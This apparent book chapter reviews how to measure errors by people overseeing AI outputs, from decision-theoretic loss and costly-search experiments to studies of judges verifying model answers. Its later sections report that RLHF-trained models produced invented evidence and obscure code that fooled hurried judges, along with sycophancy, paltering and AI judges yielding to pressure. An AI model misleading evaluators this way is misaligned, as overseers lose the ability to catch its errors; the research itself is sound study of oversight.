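To calculate avoidable loss, an evaluator must know what each outcome is worth, what each possible check costs and what the overseer had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a check costs 20 points, and a patch gains 100 points if it works and loses 50 if it doesn't. Merging the patch unchecked is right if it has a 90% chance of working and wrong if it has a 50% chance, but a log of the decision looks the same in either case.

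A formula from Huang and colleagues shows how much information the calculation takes. For a worker who has delegated a task, the net gain from a check is

(1 − *pₐ*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *p_w* − *C*] × *φ* − cost of the check

Here *pₐ* is the chance that the AI succeeded, and *b* and *l* are what the worker gains from success and loses from failure. *p_w* is the chance that the worker succeeds on redoing the task, *C* is the effort of redoing it, and *φ* is the chance that the check exposes an error. In the paper's illustrative settings, with *C* at 1.5, a check that caught every error would be worth 3.15 to a worker who believed the AI was right 65% of the time and 0.9 to one who believed it was right 90% of the time, before subtracting the effort of checking.

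The table of patches doesn't include the time spent checking. Suppose Ruth's checking takes 30 points' worth of time per request and Tom's takes 5. Ruth then nets 22 points per request and Tom nets 21. If the best policy would net 35, their avoidable losses are 13 and 14, almost the same, although Tom's regret is more than seven times Ruth's.

An error in an experiment may also reflect what the researchers left out of the instructions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a participant who takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry has not necessarily decided badly. The fair standard is the best decision given the forecast and the scoring rule, and participants need to know both. They imagine a study in which people book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn how accurate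 the AI is and see a confidence figure, but they don't learn how often flights are late. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the best booking from this information, so the study cannot show that people rely on the AI too much.

Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flawed judgement in AI-assisted decisions. They found that only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Participants who have that information can still miss the best decision because they start with wrong beliefs, misread what is on the screen, update their beliefs badly or choose the wrong action given those beliefs. Inattention or an honest misunderstanding of the task can contribute to several of these errors.

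### Where the gold label comes from

The least expensive gold label is an answer key. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment using FEVEROUS, a database of about 80,000 statements that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables and then labelled true or false. The researchers reviewed fifty of these statements, disagreed with three of the labels, and could not determine whether three others were correct.

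Wrong labels distort the measured error rate most when the overseer is good. If 6% of labels are wrong at random, someone who errs 5% of the time will appear to err 10% of the time. Wrong labels are also more common where a strong judge disagrees with the answer key. Agarwal and colleagues examined twenty statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, disagreed with the FEVEROUS label, and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in twelve of them.

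Some researchers plant errors in the outputs, as in *Beyond Accuracy*, so they know which items contain those errors. But if an overseer rejects an item for a genuine flaw that nobody planted, the researchers will record a correct rejection as a false one. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the catch rate for planted flaws may not hold for ordinary work.

For code, researchers can run tests after the overseer has chosen. These tests miss faults that nobody wrote a test for, and they can fail a correct patch that solves the problem in a way the test writer did not expect.

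Researchers can also carry out research proposals in full, but the expense keeps samples small. A good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution, and the team may change the plan along the way. Laboratories ordinarily carry out only the proposals they select, so nobody learns what the rejected ones were worth. To calculate regret, a study has to carry out some of the rejected proposals too.

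When none of this is feasible, researchers often rely on expert opinion. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide peer review between people and a language model, using about 3,400 papers from a machine-learning conference. It treats the human reviewers' assessments as the truth. This makes sense for predicting reviewers' assessments, but it counts any mistake the reviewers share as correct.

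Agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they all agree on 52% of items, and 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. Now suppose that 15% of items fool all three and that they err independently on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall. They now agree on 86% of items, which makes them look more reliable, but about 17% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

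### Watching the overseer choose

A gold label shows whether a choice was correct, but researchers need other records to study how the overseer made it. The simplest are time spent and pages opened. Agarwal and colleagues logged how long participants spent on each statement and whether they clicked a link to a Google search, then asked whether they had used any outside source. Participants clicked the link for 36% of statements but reported using a source for 64%. Either the log missed searches made in other windows or some participants overreported their use of sources. Time is also ambiguous, because a long pause may mean careful thought or an interruption, and participants in this experiment became faster with practice, possibly without losing accuracy.

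Neither record shows whether someone saw the better candidate and rejected it or stopped before reaching it. To investigate this, an experimenter can ask participants to keep their current choice marked, and pay them for whichever option is marked at a random moment. Because any moment might count, participants have a reason to move the mark as soon as they find something better. The sequence of marks can then show whether a person kept switching to better options until one met some standard, then stopped. It doesn't show which options they looked at and passed over, and having to keep a choice marked may change how people search.

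To test whether people know what they chose, experimenters can also secretly swap the chosen item for a rejected one after the decision, then ask the person to explain the choice. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice the swap. If someone defends a code patch they rejected a minute earlier, their explanation is poor evidence of why they chose the other one. It doesn't show that they chose badly, because they may have judged well and then forgotten the details, or noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. The method also depends on deception, which makes it hard to use on real work.

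### Splitting a loss into its causes

A poor score may reflect a poor decision-maker or a task in which the information was nearly useless. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by comparing participants with an imaginary person who uses all the available information perfectly.

One example is deciding whether to salt a car park overnight. Salting it when there is no frost loses 10 points, and leaving it unsalted when there is frost loses 100. The forecast chance of frost is about 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. Someone who knows only the average chance, about 8%, should never salt, and loses an average of 8.0 points a night. Someone who uses the forecast perfectly salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses an average of 5.7. The forecast is therefore worth at most 2.3 points a night, and a participant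 who loses an average of 7 has gained about two-fifths of that.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same approach to AI advice. They look at cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define reliance as the share of those cases in which the final decision follows the AI. They then compare several average scores. *R₀* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own answer, whichever is better. *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks between the two answers case by case. *Rᵐ* is the best score an ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the participants did, and *B* is the participants' own score. The loss then splits in two:

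Reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / (*R* − *R₀*)

Discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R₀*)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If *R₀* is 70, *R* is 80, *Rᵐ* is 79 and *B* is 72, reliance loss is 0.1 and discrimination loss is 0.7, so telling these people to trust the AI less would recover very little of the loss.

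Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of both barely beat following the AI every time. The experiment therefore could hardly have shown that people and AI do better together.

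An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest shows why it helps to separate the two losses. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The original analysis, which compared accuracy, had found no clear difference.

The framework assumes that the ideal decision-maker can read a case without spending time or effort. A participant who skips a long passage because it isn't worth the time to read will therefore seem unable to tell good advice from bad. The total gap *R* − *B* resembles avoidable loss calculated as if checking took no effort, so it will usually overstate the loss a sensible person could have avoided. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because a model fitted to the data can memorize each answer. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions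 using a cautious version of the score that groups similar cases.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves a related result for squared error and similar scoring rules. The benefit of advice equals the most an ideal user could gain from it, minus a penalty for how the actual user departs from the ideal. If the penalty exceeds that gain, people do worse with the advice than without it.

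### The effect of advice when people stop trying

Agarwal and colleagues estimate a single curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI puts its chance of being true at *x*. The AI's figures are calibrated, so 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. People who see a confident AI prediction may put less effort into their own checking. Predicting their accuracy from first principles would therefore require a model of how people form beliefs, weigh advice and decide when to stop checking. Estimating the curve directly avoids the need for such a model.

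To estimate the curve, the researchers showed 1,501 participants the AI's figure for each of 30 statements, recorded whether each verdict was right, and drew a smooth line through the results. If someone shown 0.95 skips a search they would otherwise have made, *V*(0.95) already includes the lost accuracy, so the researchers don't need to know how much the person's effort fell, or why.

Expected accuracy with advice is the average of *V*(*x*) over all the AI's figures. Participants without advice know only that about 65% of the statements are true, so their expected accuracy is *V*(0.65). The difference is the net effect of the advice, including any accuracy lost because participants make less effort. The curve also shows when advice should replace the person. Following the AI blindly is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so the person makes the result worse wherever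 *V*(*x*) is lower than that.

All this assumes that accuracy varies with the AI's message only through *x*. But if a person knows exactly what the AI knows, *x* could be 0.5 both when the AI is undecided about a statement and when it is certain but reveals nothing. The person would be undecided in the first case and right half the time, but certain in the second and always right. The experiment had a milder form of this problem, as statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. The curve predicted that advice would add about 6 percentage points to accuracy, and in a second experiment it added 3.5. Predictions for the other ways of presenting advice were closer.

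The curve reflects both reduced effort and poor use of the evidence. To measure part of the second effect, Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to combine each participant's stated probability with the AI's. The model made fewer errors than the participants, which implies that at least 7.7% of their errors came from weighing the evidence badly. The true share could be higher, because participants may have known things that their stated probabilities did not convey. To estimate the effect of reduced effort, the researchers had to bring back some assumptions about behaviour, including that everyone updates their beliefs in the same way.

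*V* counts only correct answers, although Agarwal and colleagues note that the method can also include effort if researchers can observe it. Including effort can change whether a participant's choice counts as a mistake. Each correct verdict earned 35 cents, and a lottery rewarded accurate probabilities. If five more seconds of searching would have raised the chance of a correct verdict by one percentage point, the extra time would have earned about a third of a cent, or roughly $2.50 an hour, not counting the lottery. At that rate, many people would reasonably move on to the next statement.

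## Laboratory experiments on costly search

A fact-checker may be right to give up a search that would earn her a third of a cent, but nobody else can see how much the extra seconds matter to her. Economists studied this trade-off between effort and reward long before chatbots, by paying people to choose among options whose value they had to work out or pay to see. The experimenters knew what every option was worth, so they could measure each error in dollars. Much of this work tests either satisficing or rational inattention, two ideas about how people save effort.

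### Satisficing and rational inattention

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations that economic theory assumed. He suggested that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one. The dividing line is the person's aspiration level. For example, someone selling a house might accept any offer of $15,000 or more. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon noted that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. People who use this rule also don't have to estimate the cost of further searching.

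Weitzman's reservation value is also a standard for stopping, but it is calculated from known odds and fees, while Simon's seller may just have a price in mind. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing the task and checking whether people's standards change as the optimal standard would.

Rational inattention starts from a chooser who can learn a little about every option instead of everything about a few. In the version by Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, she decides what to find out and how precisely, and pays for the amount of information she takes in. That amount is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask, and *λ* is the price per unit. Her best plan makes her choices partly random. She picks option *i* with probability

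*Pᵢ* = *wᵢ* e^(*vᵢ*/*λ*) / Σⱼ *wⱼ* e^(*vⱼ*/*λ*)

Here *vᵢ* is the option's true value, and the weight *wᵢ* is the chance that she would pick it before learning anything about the case. If all the options look alike at the start, the weights are equal and cancel, which leaves the multinomial logit formula that economists have long used to describe choices.

Suppose three options look alike and are worth 10, 8 and 5. At a *λ* of 2, she picks the best one 69% of the time and the worst 6% of the time. At a *λ* of 5, she picks the best 49% of the time and the worst 18%. She always picks the best if information takes no effort to get, and picks whatever looked best beforehand if it takes too much effort to be worth getting. Multiplying every value by ten has the same effect on her choices as dividing *λ* by ten, so people should pay more attention when more is at stake. Caplin and Dean, in *Revealed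 Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, report that participants in their experiment adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory predicts, at least in simple cases.

First impressions matter more when paying attention takes more effort, which a higher *λ* represents. Suppose an option worth 5 initially looks better than one worth 10, so their weights are 80% and 20%. If those weights stay fixed, the chooser picks the worse option 25% of the time when *λ* is 2 and 60% when it is 5. In the full model, the weights also change with *λ*.

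The exponential form depends on how the model penalizes acquiring information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that for any given set of prior beliefs, other penalties can produce the choice probabilities of a much wider family of models. So choices that don't fit the logit formula may still come from someone who allocates attention sensibly.

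### Choosing among sums

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) gave New York University students lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a sum written out in words, with either three or seven additions and subtractions, and was worth its answer in dollars. Most options were worth a few dollars, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35, and the students saw a graph of how the values were distributed. In the main version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and the experimenters paid each student for two rounds picked at random.

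The students missed the best option 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of what the best option was worth. Results varied enormously with the task:

| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best option | Average loss | Estimated stopping threshold | Missed the best option when paid for provisional choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $10.05 | 11% |
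| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $8.41 | 47% |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.73 | 26% |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $8.39 | 59% |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $16.38 | 38% |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.39 | 81% |

To find out how students missed the best option, Caplin and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which 76 participants were paid the value of whichever option they had marked at a random moment within two minutes. Participants nearly always switched to a better option, though in about 10% of rounds they switched to a worse one at least once. They seem to have worked out one sum at a time and kept the best option found so far.

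Participants also tended to stop once they had a good enough option. For each condition, the researchers estimated a threshold value. People mostly kept searching while their best option was below it and stopped when it was above. This rule matched about 86% of decisions with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% by chance. A rule of stopping after a fixed time did much worse. People who found a valuable option right away stopped early, and those who switched most often took longest.

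About half the participants worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best option when it was near the bottom. In a separate experiment that mixed easy and hard sums, people also tended to start with the easy ones. People could therefore miss a good option because it was low on the list or tedious to work out.

The results so far seem to fit Simon's theory, but an optimal searcher would also have a threshold. The optimal threshold would be lower for longer sums, as the students' thresholds were. It would not depend on the number of options in the list, because the gain from working out one more sum depends only on the best value found so far. However, the students' thresholds rose with the length of the list.

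The reservation-value formula shows how large this inconsistency is. A student who stops at $10.05 behaves as though working out one more short sum costs her about 32 cents of prize money. One who stops at $16.38 behaves as though it costs about 6 cents. The sums were of the same kind, so students were either stopping too early on short lists or too late on long ones. The experiment can't show which, because only the student knows how unpleasant the arithmetic is. (With two rounds in about thirty paying out, 32 cents of prize money was really worth about 2 cents.)

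Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may search longer in large sets in everyday life to learn what is available, and bring the habit into the laboratory. Another result also points to a rule of thumb. In the version that paid for provisional choices, a late discovery was less likely to count. An optimal searcher would therefore have lowered her threshold as time passed, but the researchers found no sign that students did.

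Students also made worse final choices when the researchers paid for provisional ones. Averaged over the six conditions, they missed the best option 44% of the time, compared with 34% in the main version. A two-minute limit alone raised the figure to 40%, so it explains part of the difference. The weaker reward for late discoveries may explain the rest.

A rival explanation is that students looked at every option and miscalculated. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model of this, which has the same form as the logit formula with equal weights and a separate *λ* for each condition. They report that it predicts a failure rate of only 44% in the hardest condition, against the actual 81%. That comparison looks doubtful, because a logit model fitted by maximum likelihood reproduces the average value of the options people chose, so its predicted losses should match the real ones. A rough calculation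 from the noise level they report gives a failure rate of about 80%.

The record of switches is better evidence against full but careless search. People who misjudged sums that badly would have switched to worse options much more often than the students did. Rational inattention could still describe the final choices, since its formula doesn't specify the steps that lead to them. To fit these data, *λ* would have to nearly double between lists of 10 and 40 short sums. That could happen if people have a fixed amount of attention and must spread it more thinly over a longer list.

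### Which option to check first

When options differ, people also have to decide which to inspect first. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, studied this decision with 129 Harvard students and a game very close to Weitzman's. Each round offered a guaranteed $1 and two risky projects. A student could pay $1 to find out whether a risky project paid off, and could take a project only after finding out that it did.

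In one round, a long shot paid $21 with probability 0.09 and a safer project paid $10 with probability 0.76. Their reservation values are $9.89 and $8.68, so the best plan starts with the long shot. Someone who treats each check as if it were her last will start with the safer project, because checking it alone has the higher expected gain.

The experiment included five games of this type. Students made the optimal first move 34% of the time and the short-sighted one 63% of the time. Only 11% followed the optimal plan to the end in all five games, and 47% never did. In five other games, the optimal and short-sighted first moves were the same, and 74% of students made that move.

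The published odds imply that a student who follows the short-sighted plan instead of the optimal one loses between 2 and 10 cents per game on average, out of expected earnings of roughly $7 to $10. Nearly two-thirds of the first moves were mistakes of this kind, but the avoidable loss was at most about 1.4% of expected earnings.

People may not be short-sighted in every such game. A referee suggested one in which the long shot pays $70 with probability 0.1 and the safer project pays $10 with probability 0.8. Someone thinking one check ahead would still choose the safer project, but students might well choose the long shot. Gabaix and colleagues accept this possibility and note that people may give small probabilities too much weight.

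### Too early or too late

In a second experiment, 388 Harvard students chose among eight goods, each worth the sum of ten numbers. They could see the first number for every good and had to click to reveal the others one at a time. In one version, they had 25 minutes to play as many rounds as they liked, with a 20-second wait between rounds, so every extra click left less time for later rounds.

In an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues, students opened an average of 26 of the 72 hidden boxes per round. A model that calculates only one step ahead, with time valued at what students could expect to earn, opened about 16. The team concluded that students would have earned more by opening fewer boxes per round and playing more rounds. The model only approximates the optimal strategy, which is too complex for a supercomputer to compute, but in this version of the game it earns at least 71% of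 what the optimal strategy would.

The researchers were unsure whether the result would hold for other games, because earlier experiments had often found the opposite. In studies they cite by Carl Kogut and Joep Sonnemans, people searched less than theory predicted and reacted too strongly to the total they had already spent on searching. How search costs were imposed may explain part of the difference. People who pay for each search can see their total spending rise, whereas students who spent longer on one round missed the chance to earn money in rounds they didn't reach.

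The results are also evidence against simple satisficing, in which a person decides whether to stop by looking at the value of the best option so far. That value had a fairly weak effect. The expected gain from further clicking mattered most, and the number of boxes already open mattered about half as much. The versions of satisficing the researchers simulated could not predict which rounds students would spend longest on, whereas the short-sighted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with what students did.

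The difference from the sums experiment may come from the task. People learn little about an option's value from a half-finished sum, so they have to finish it before they can judge the option. When a good has ten separate numbers, they can learn a little about it, switch to another and come back. AI outputs include both kinds. A proof with one unchecked step may still be worthless, while an overseer can sample a report's citations and judge the rest fairly well.

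Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose from sets of different sizes under time pressure. Participants were good at picking the best of the options they had looked at, and they decided when to stop looking in a way that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. They also looked more often at certain parts of the screen, which biased their choices. As in the sums experiment, people missed good options largely because they never looked at them.

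### From sums to AI outputs

An overseer choosing among forty patches is likely to leave some unread, just as the students left some sums unsolved. If she reads from the top, whoever orders the list influences which patch she picks. Randomizing the order would at least stop the same kind of patch from always coming last.

The students' error rates are a poor guide to an overseer's, partly because Caplin and colleagues generated the sums so that neither the first number nor the largest one hinted at the total. But AI outputs are full of easily noticed cues, such as polish. In the rational-inattention formula, polish raises an option's weight, and a high enough *λ* can then make the overseer choose a polished bad answer most of the time. A fully rational overseer would allow for this, but only if she knew how often polished answers are bad.

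The students also knew the range of values before they started, and they could find an option's exact value by working its sum correctly. An overseer often has neither advantage, so she can check every candidate carefully and still replace a good one with a worse one. An overseer's bad choice can also do damage, whereas the worst option in the sums experiment was worth $0.

Higher stakes should make overseers more careful than laboratory subjects, but checking AI output also takes longer than checking a laboratory task. In the rational-inattention model, the predicted error rate depends only on the ratio of the choice's value to the cost of information, so multiplying both by sixty leaves it unchanged. Small-stakes experiments would then be more informative than they look, if people respond to stakes this way outside the simple cases that Caplin and Dean tested.

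Nobody advised the students before they began, but an overseer often sees an AI's opinion before deciding what to check. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies this case theoretically, assuming that the overseer interprets the advice correctly and checks only as much as is worth her effort. Advice can make her final decisions worse on average when there are three or more possibilities, but not when there are only two, such as a patch working or not.

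One example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment helps a little if the patient is at low risk and a lot if the illness is severe, but does harm if the patient has a condition that rules it out. Without advice, the doctor would run tests. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though they would have improved her decisions. Skipping them is sensible because it saves her effort, but her patients may do worse.

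## Experiments that compare verdicts on AI outputs with known answers

An AI model's wrong answers may be harder to reject than the low-value sums in the laboratory experiments, because the model is trained to give answers people like. Researchers can measure this by comparing people's verdicts with known answers. They usually ask people to judge one output at a time rather than choose among several.

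### Wrong answers that win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They had people judge outputs that two language models produced before and after the training. Each model had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

One task used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, whose passages are roughly 5,000 tokens long, or perhaps 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. A judge saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage, so the judges had to search for the relevant part or rely on the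 argument. The gold labels came from three to five readers who had no time limit.

The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a program, and the judge had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. Judges could write their own tests and run the program on them. A program's gold label was "correct" only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem.

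The reading judges were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programming judges were ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues originally hired 45 reading judges and 20 programming judges but dropped those who did badly, carelessly or dishonestly in a training round, including readers who blindly agreed with the model, so ordinary raters might do worse. Reading judges earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

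These judges supplied none of the training signal. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments in an earlier study. Another was trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. For programming, Wen and colleagues used a stand-in for human verdicts. Judges in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated more strongly with the judges' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49). The correlation between one judge's verdicts and another's was 0.63.

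| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Rise in approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Reading, ChatbotArena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

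Judges approved more outputs after the training, although the outputs were barely more correct. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points (the abstract writes these as percentages), which means judges accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases. After the first kind of reading training, judges were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The judges worked at least as hard when evaluating the trained model. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

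The judges' actual confidence is harder to determine. A programming judge who claimed full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. Claiming full confidence therefore paid more on average for anyone with more than a one in six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence levels as real probabilities.

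### How training selects for what convinces

Training can raise the false positive rate even if the judges are as able as before. Suppose a model can't solve a certain kind of problem, and half its wrong answers are tidy and half are clumsy. Hurried judges accept 60% of the tidy ones and 20% of the clumsy ones, or 40% overall. RLHF makes the kinds of answers that judges approve more common. If it raises the tidy share to 90%, the same judges will accept 56% of the wrong answers. If the judges checked every answer fully, they would reject both kinds, and the model could raise its reward only by solving the problems.

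The outputs Wen and colleagues examined fit this account. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the invented evidence was more convincing afterwards. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which judges easily spotted. After RLHF, it argued consistently for the wrong option.

After RLHF, the programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, and its code was harder to follow. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. In one pair of programs, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the one written after it passed 26.8%. The judge found the error in the earlier program because its layout was clear, but accepted the later one.

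Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. On reading questions, judges often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", because the training had not rewarded good explanations.

Raters can reward agreement, just as they can reward tidiness. Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, argue that when raters prefer replies that accept the user's premise, a model can come to accept false premises too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. But the model also used more empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

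Some of the errors in Wen's experiment came from deadlines that the judges had not chosen. Judges on the reading task used all the time they had, so they could not have avoided errors by working longer. A developer who buys thousands of quick verdicts decides how long each may take, and so chooses the trade-off between speed and accuracy for the raters.

Wen's judges assessed one output at a time rather than choosing among several. At the measured rates, a judge who checked ten wrong programs would accept about three if the model wrote them before RLHF and nearly five if it wrote them after. An overseer looking for one correct program among ten wrong ones would have more wrong programs left to confuse with it after RLHF.

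### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the 2024 experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reporting major bugs in its code. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). They raise problems with all three training set-ups. They corrected and reran one, and found no evidence for the original claim.

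In the LessWrong version of their critique, critics of Wen's experiment write that training on human feedback clearly gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems. But they doubt that the experiment demonstrated it.

A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post about the critique, reports that Wen says the set-up was realistic and cites two papers in support, but the commenter was not persuaded. Another remark in the discussion says that someone had an AI model search the original code and it found truncated inputs, though that person had not confirmed the finding. If the reading model never saw the part of a passage that held the answer, it could have learned little except how to sound right.

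The programming reward looks vulnerable even without bugs. A developer with 34 tests for a problem would be unlikely to train a model on only the two easiest. Wen and colleagues chose those two tests to imitate hurried judges, so the setup is a reasonable model of poor oversight, but it does not closely resemble how developers train coding systems.

The dispute is about whether ordinary RLHF produces outputs like these, but people did accept the outputs at the rates Wen and colleagues recorded. The figures from before RLHF are safer evidence of how well people judge under a short deadline, because they don't depend on the disputed training. Even then, judges accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs.

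### Choosing between two answers

People who supply comparisons for RLHF usually choose between two outputs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether they notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one reply. In four of those ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected, presented as the one they had selected.

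Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people reported none of their four swaps. One participant had picked a reply that linked Lucifer to the morning star through the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected reply, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

But people had not simply forgotten their choice in 91% of cases. AI models sorted the written explanations by content, and Wu checked the results:

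| What the explanation drew on | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The reply shown on the page, which the participant had rejected | 21% |
| The reply the participant had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 35.5% |
| The participant pointed out the swap | 9% |

So in about a third of cases, people were defending their original choice while looking at the wrong text. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the explanation explicitly said so, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps at some point.

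The swaps did not change the recorded choices, but they suggest that a written explanation is an unreliable safeguard against software that records a choice the wrong way round. As an example of such a fault, Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings, which people discovered only months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

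The choices themselves may be a bigger problem. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The labels record other raters' preferences, so they are not gold labels, and researchers had agreed with those raters only 63% of the time.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how often people chose the better reply. Suppose every pair has a better reply, people err independently, and the researchers and original raters were equally accurate. To agree 63% of the time, each must have picked the better reply about 75% of the time, because 0.75² + 0.25² is about 0.63. Wu's participants would then have picked the better of two replies, each at most 500 characters long, about 62% of the time. If many pairs had no better reply, some of the disagreement was a matter of taste and did no harm.

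Wu measured how much such errors affect training by reversing some of the labels in a set of about 160,000 comparisons and training reward models on the result. Reversing 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unseen pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. This agrees with Hou's finding that random mistakes largely cancel out in training.

Errors concentrated on close calls did much more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest difference in score, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest difference left most of the signal intact. People probably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so the results for random errors may understate the damage that human errors do. Reversing every close call is a harsh test, though, because a rater who guesses gets half of them right.

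Wu also used the reward models for best-of-n selection, with up to 64 replies per prompt. Their advantage over picking at random shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Yet every reward model gave its chosen reply a higher score when it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think selection was working. The smaller model trained on the 50% labels tended to rank replies by length.

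Using AI models as judges avoids some of these problems but adds others. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models relied on seeing their earlier reasoning to correct it. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Social pressure was far more effective than a false claim. When Wu stated a model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

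### Working less when the AI looks good

The judges in Wen's experiment kept working, but people may put in less effort when an AI advises them. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Showing participants the AI's estimates had a smaller effect overall, reducing the average time per statement from about 48 to 45 seconds and the share of statements for which people clicked the search link from 42% to 37%.

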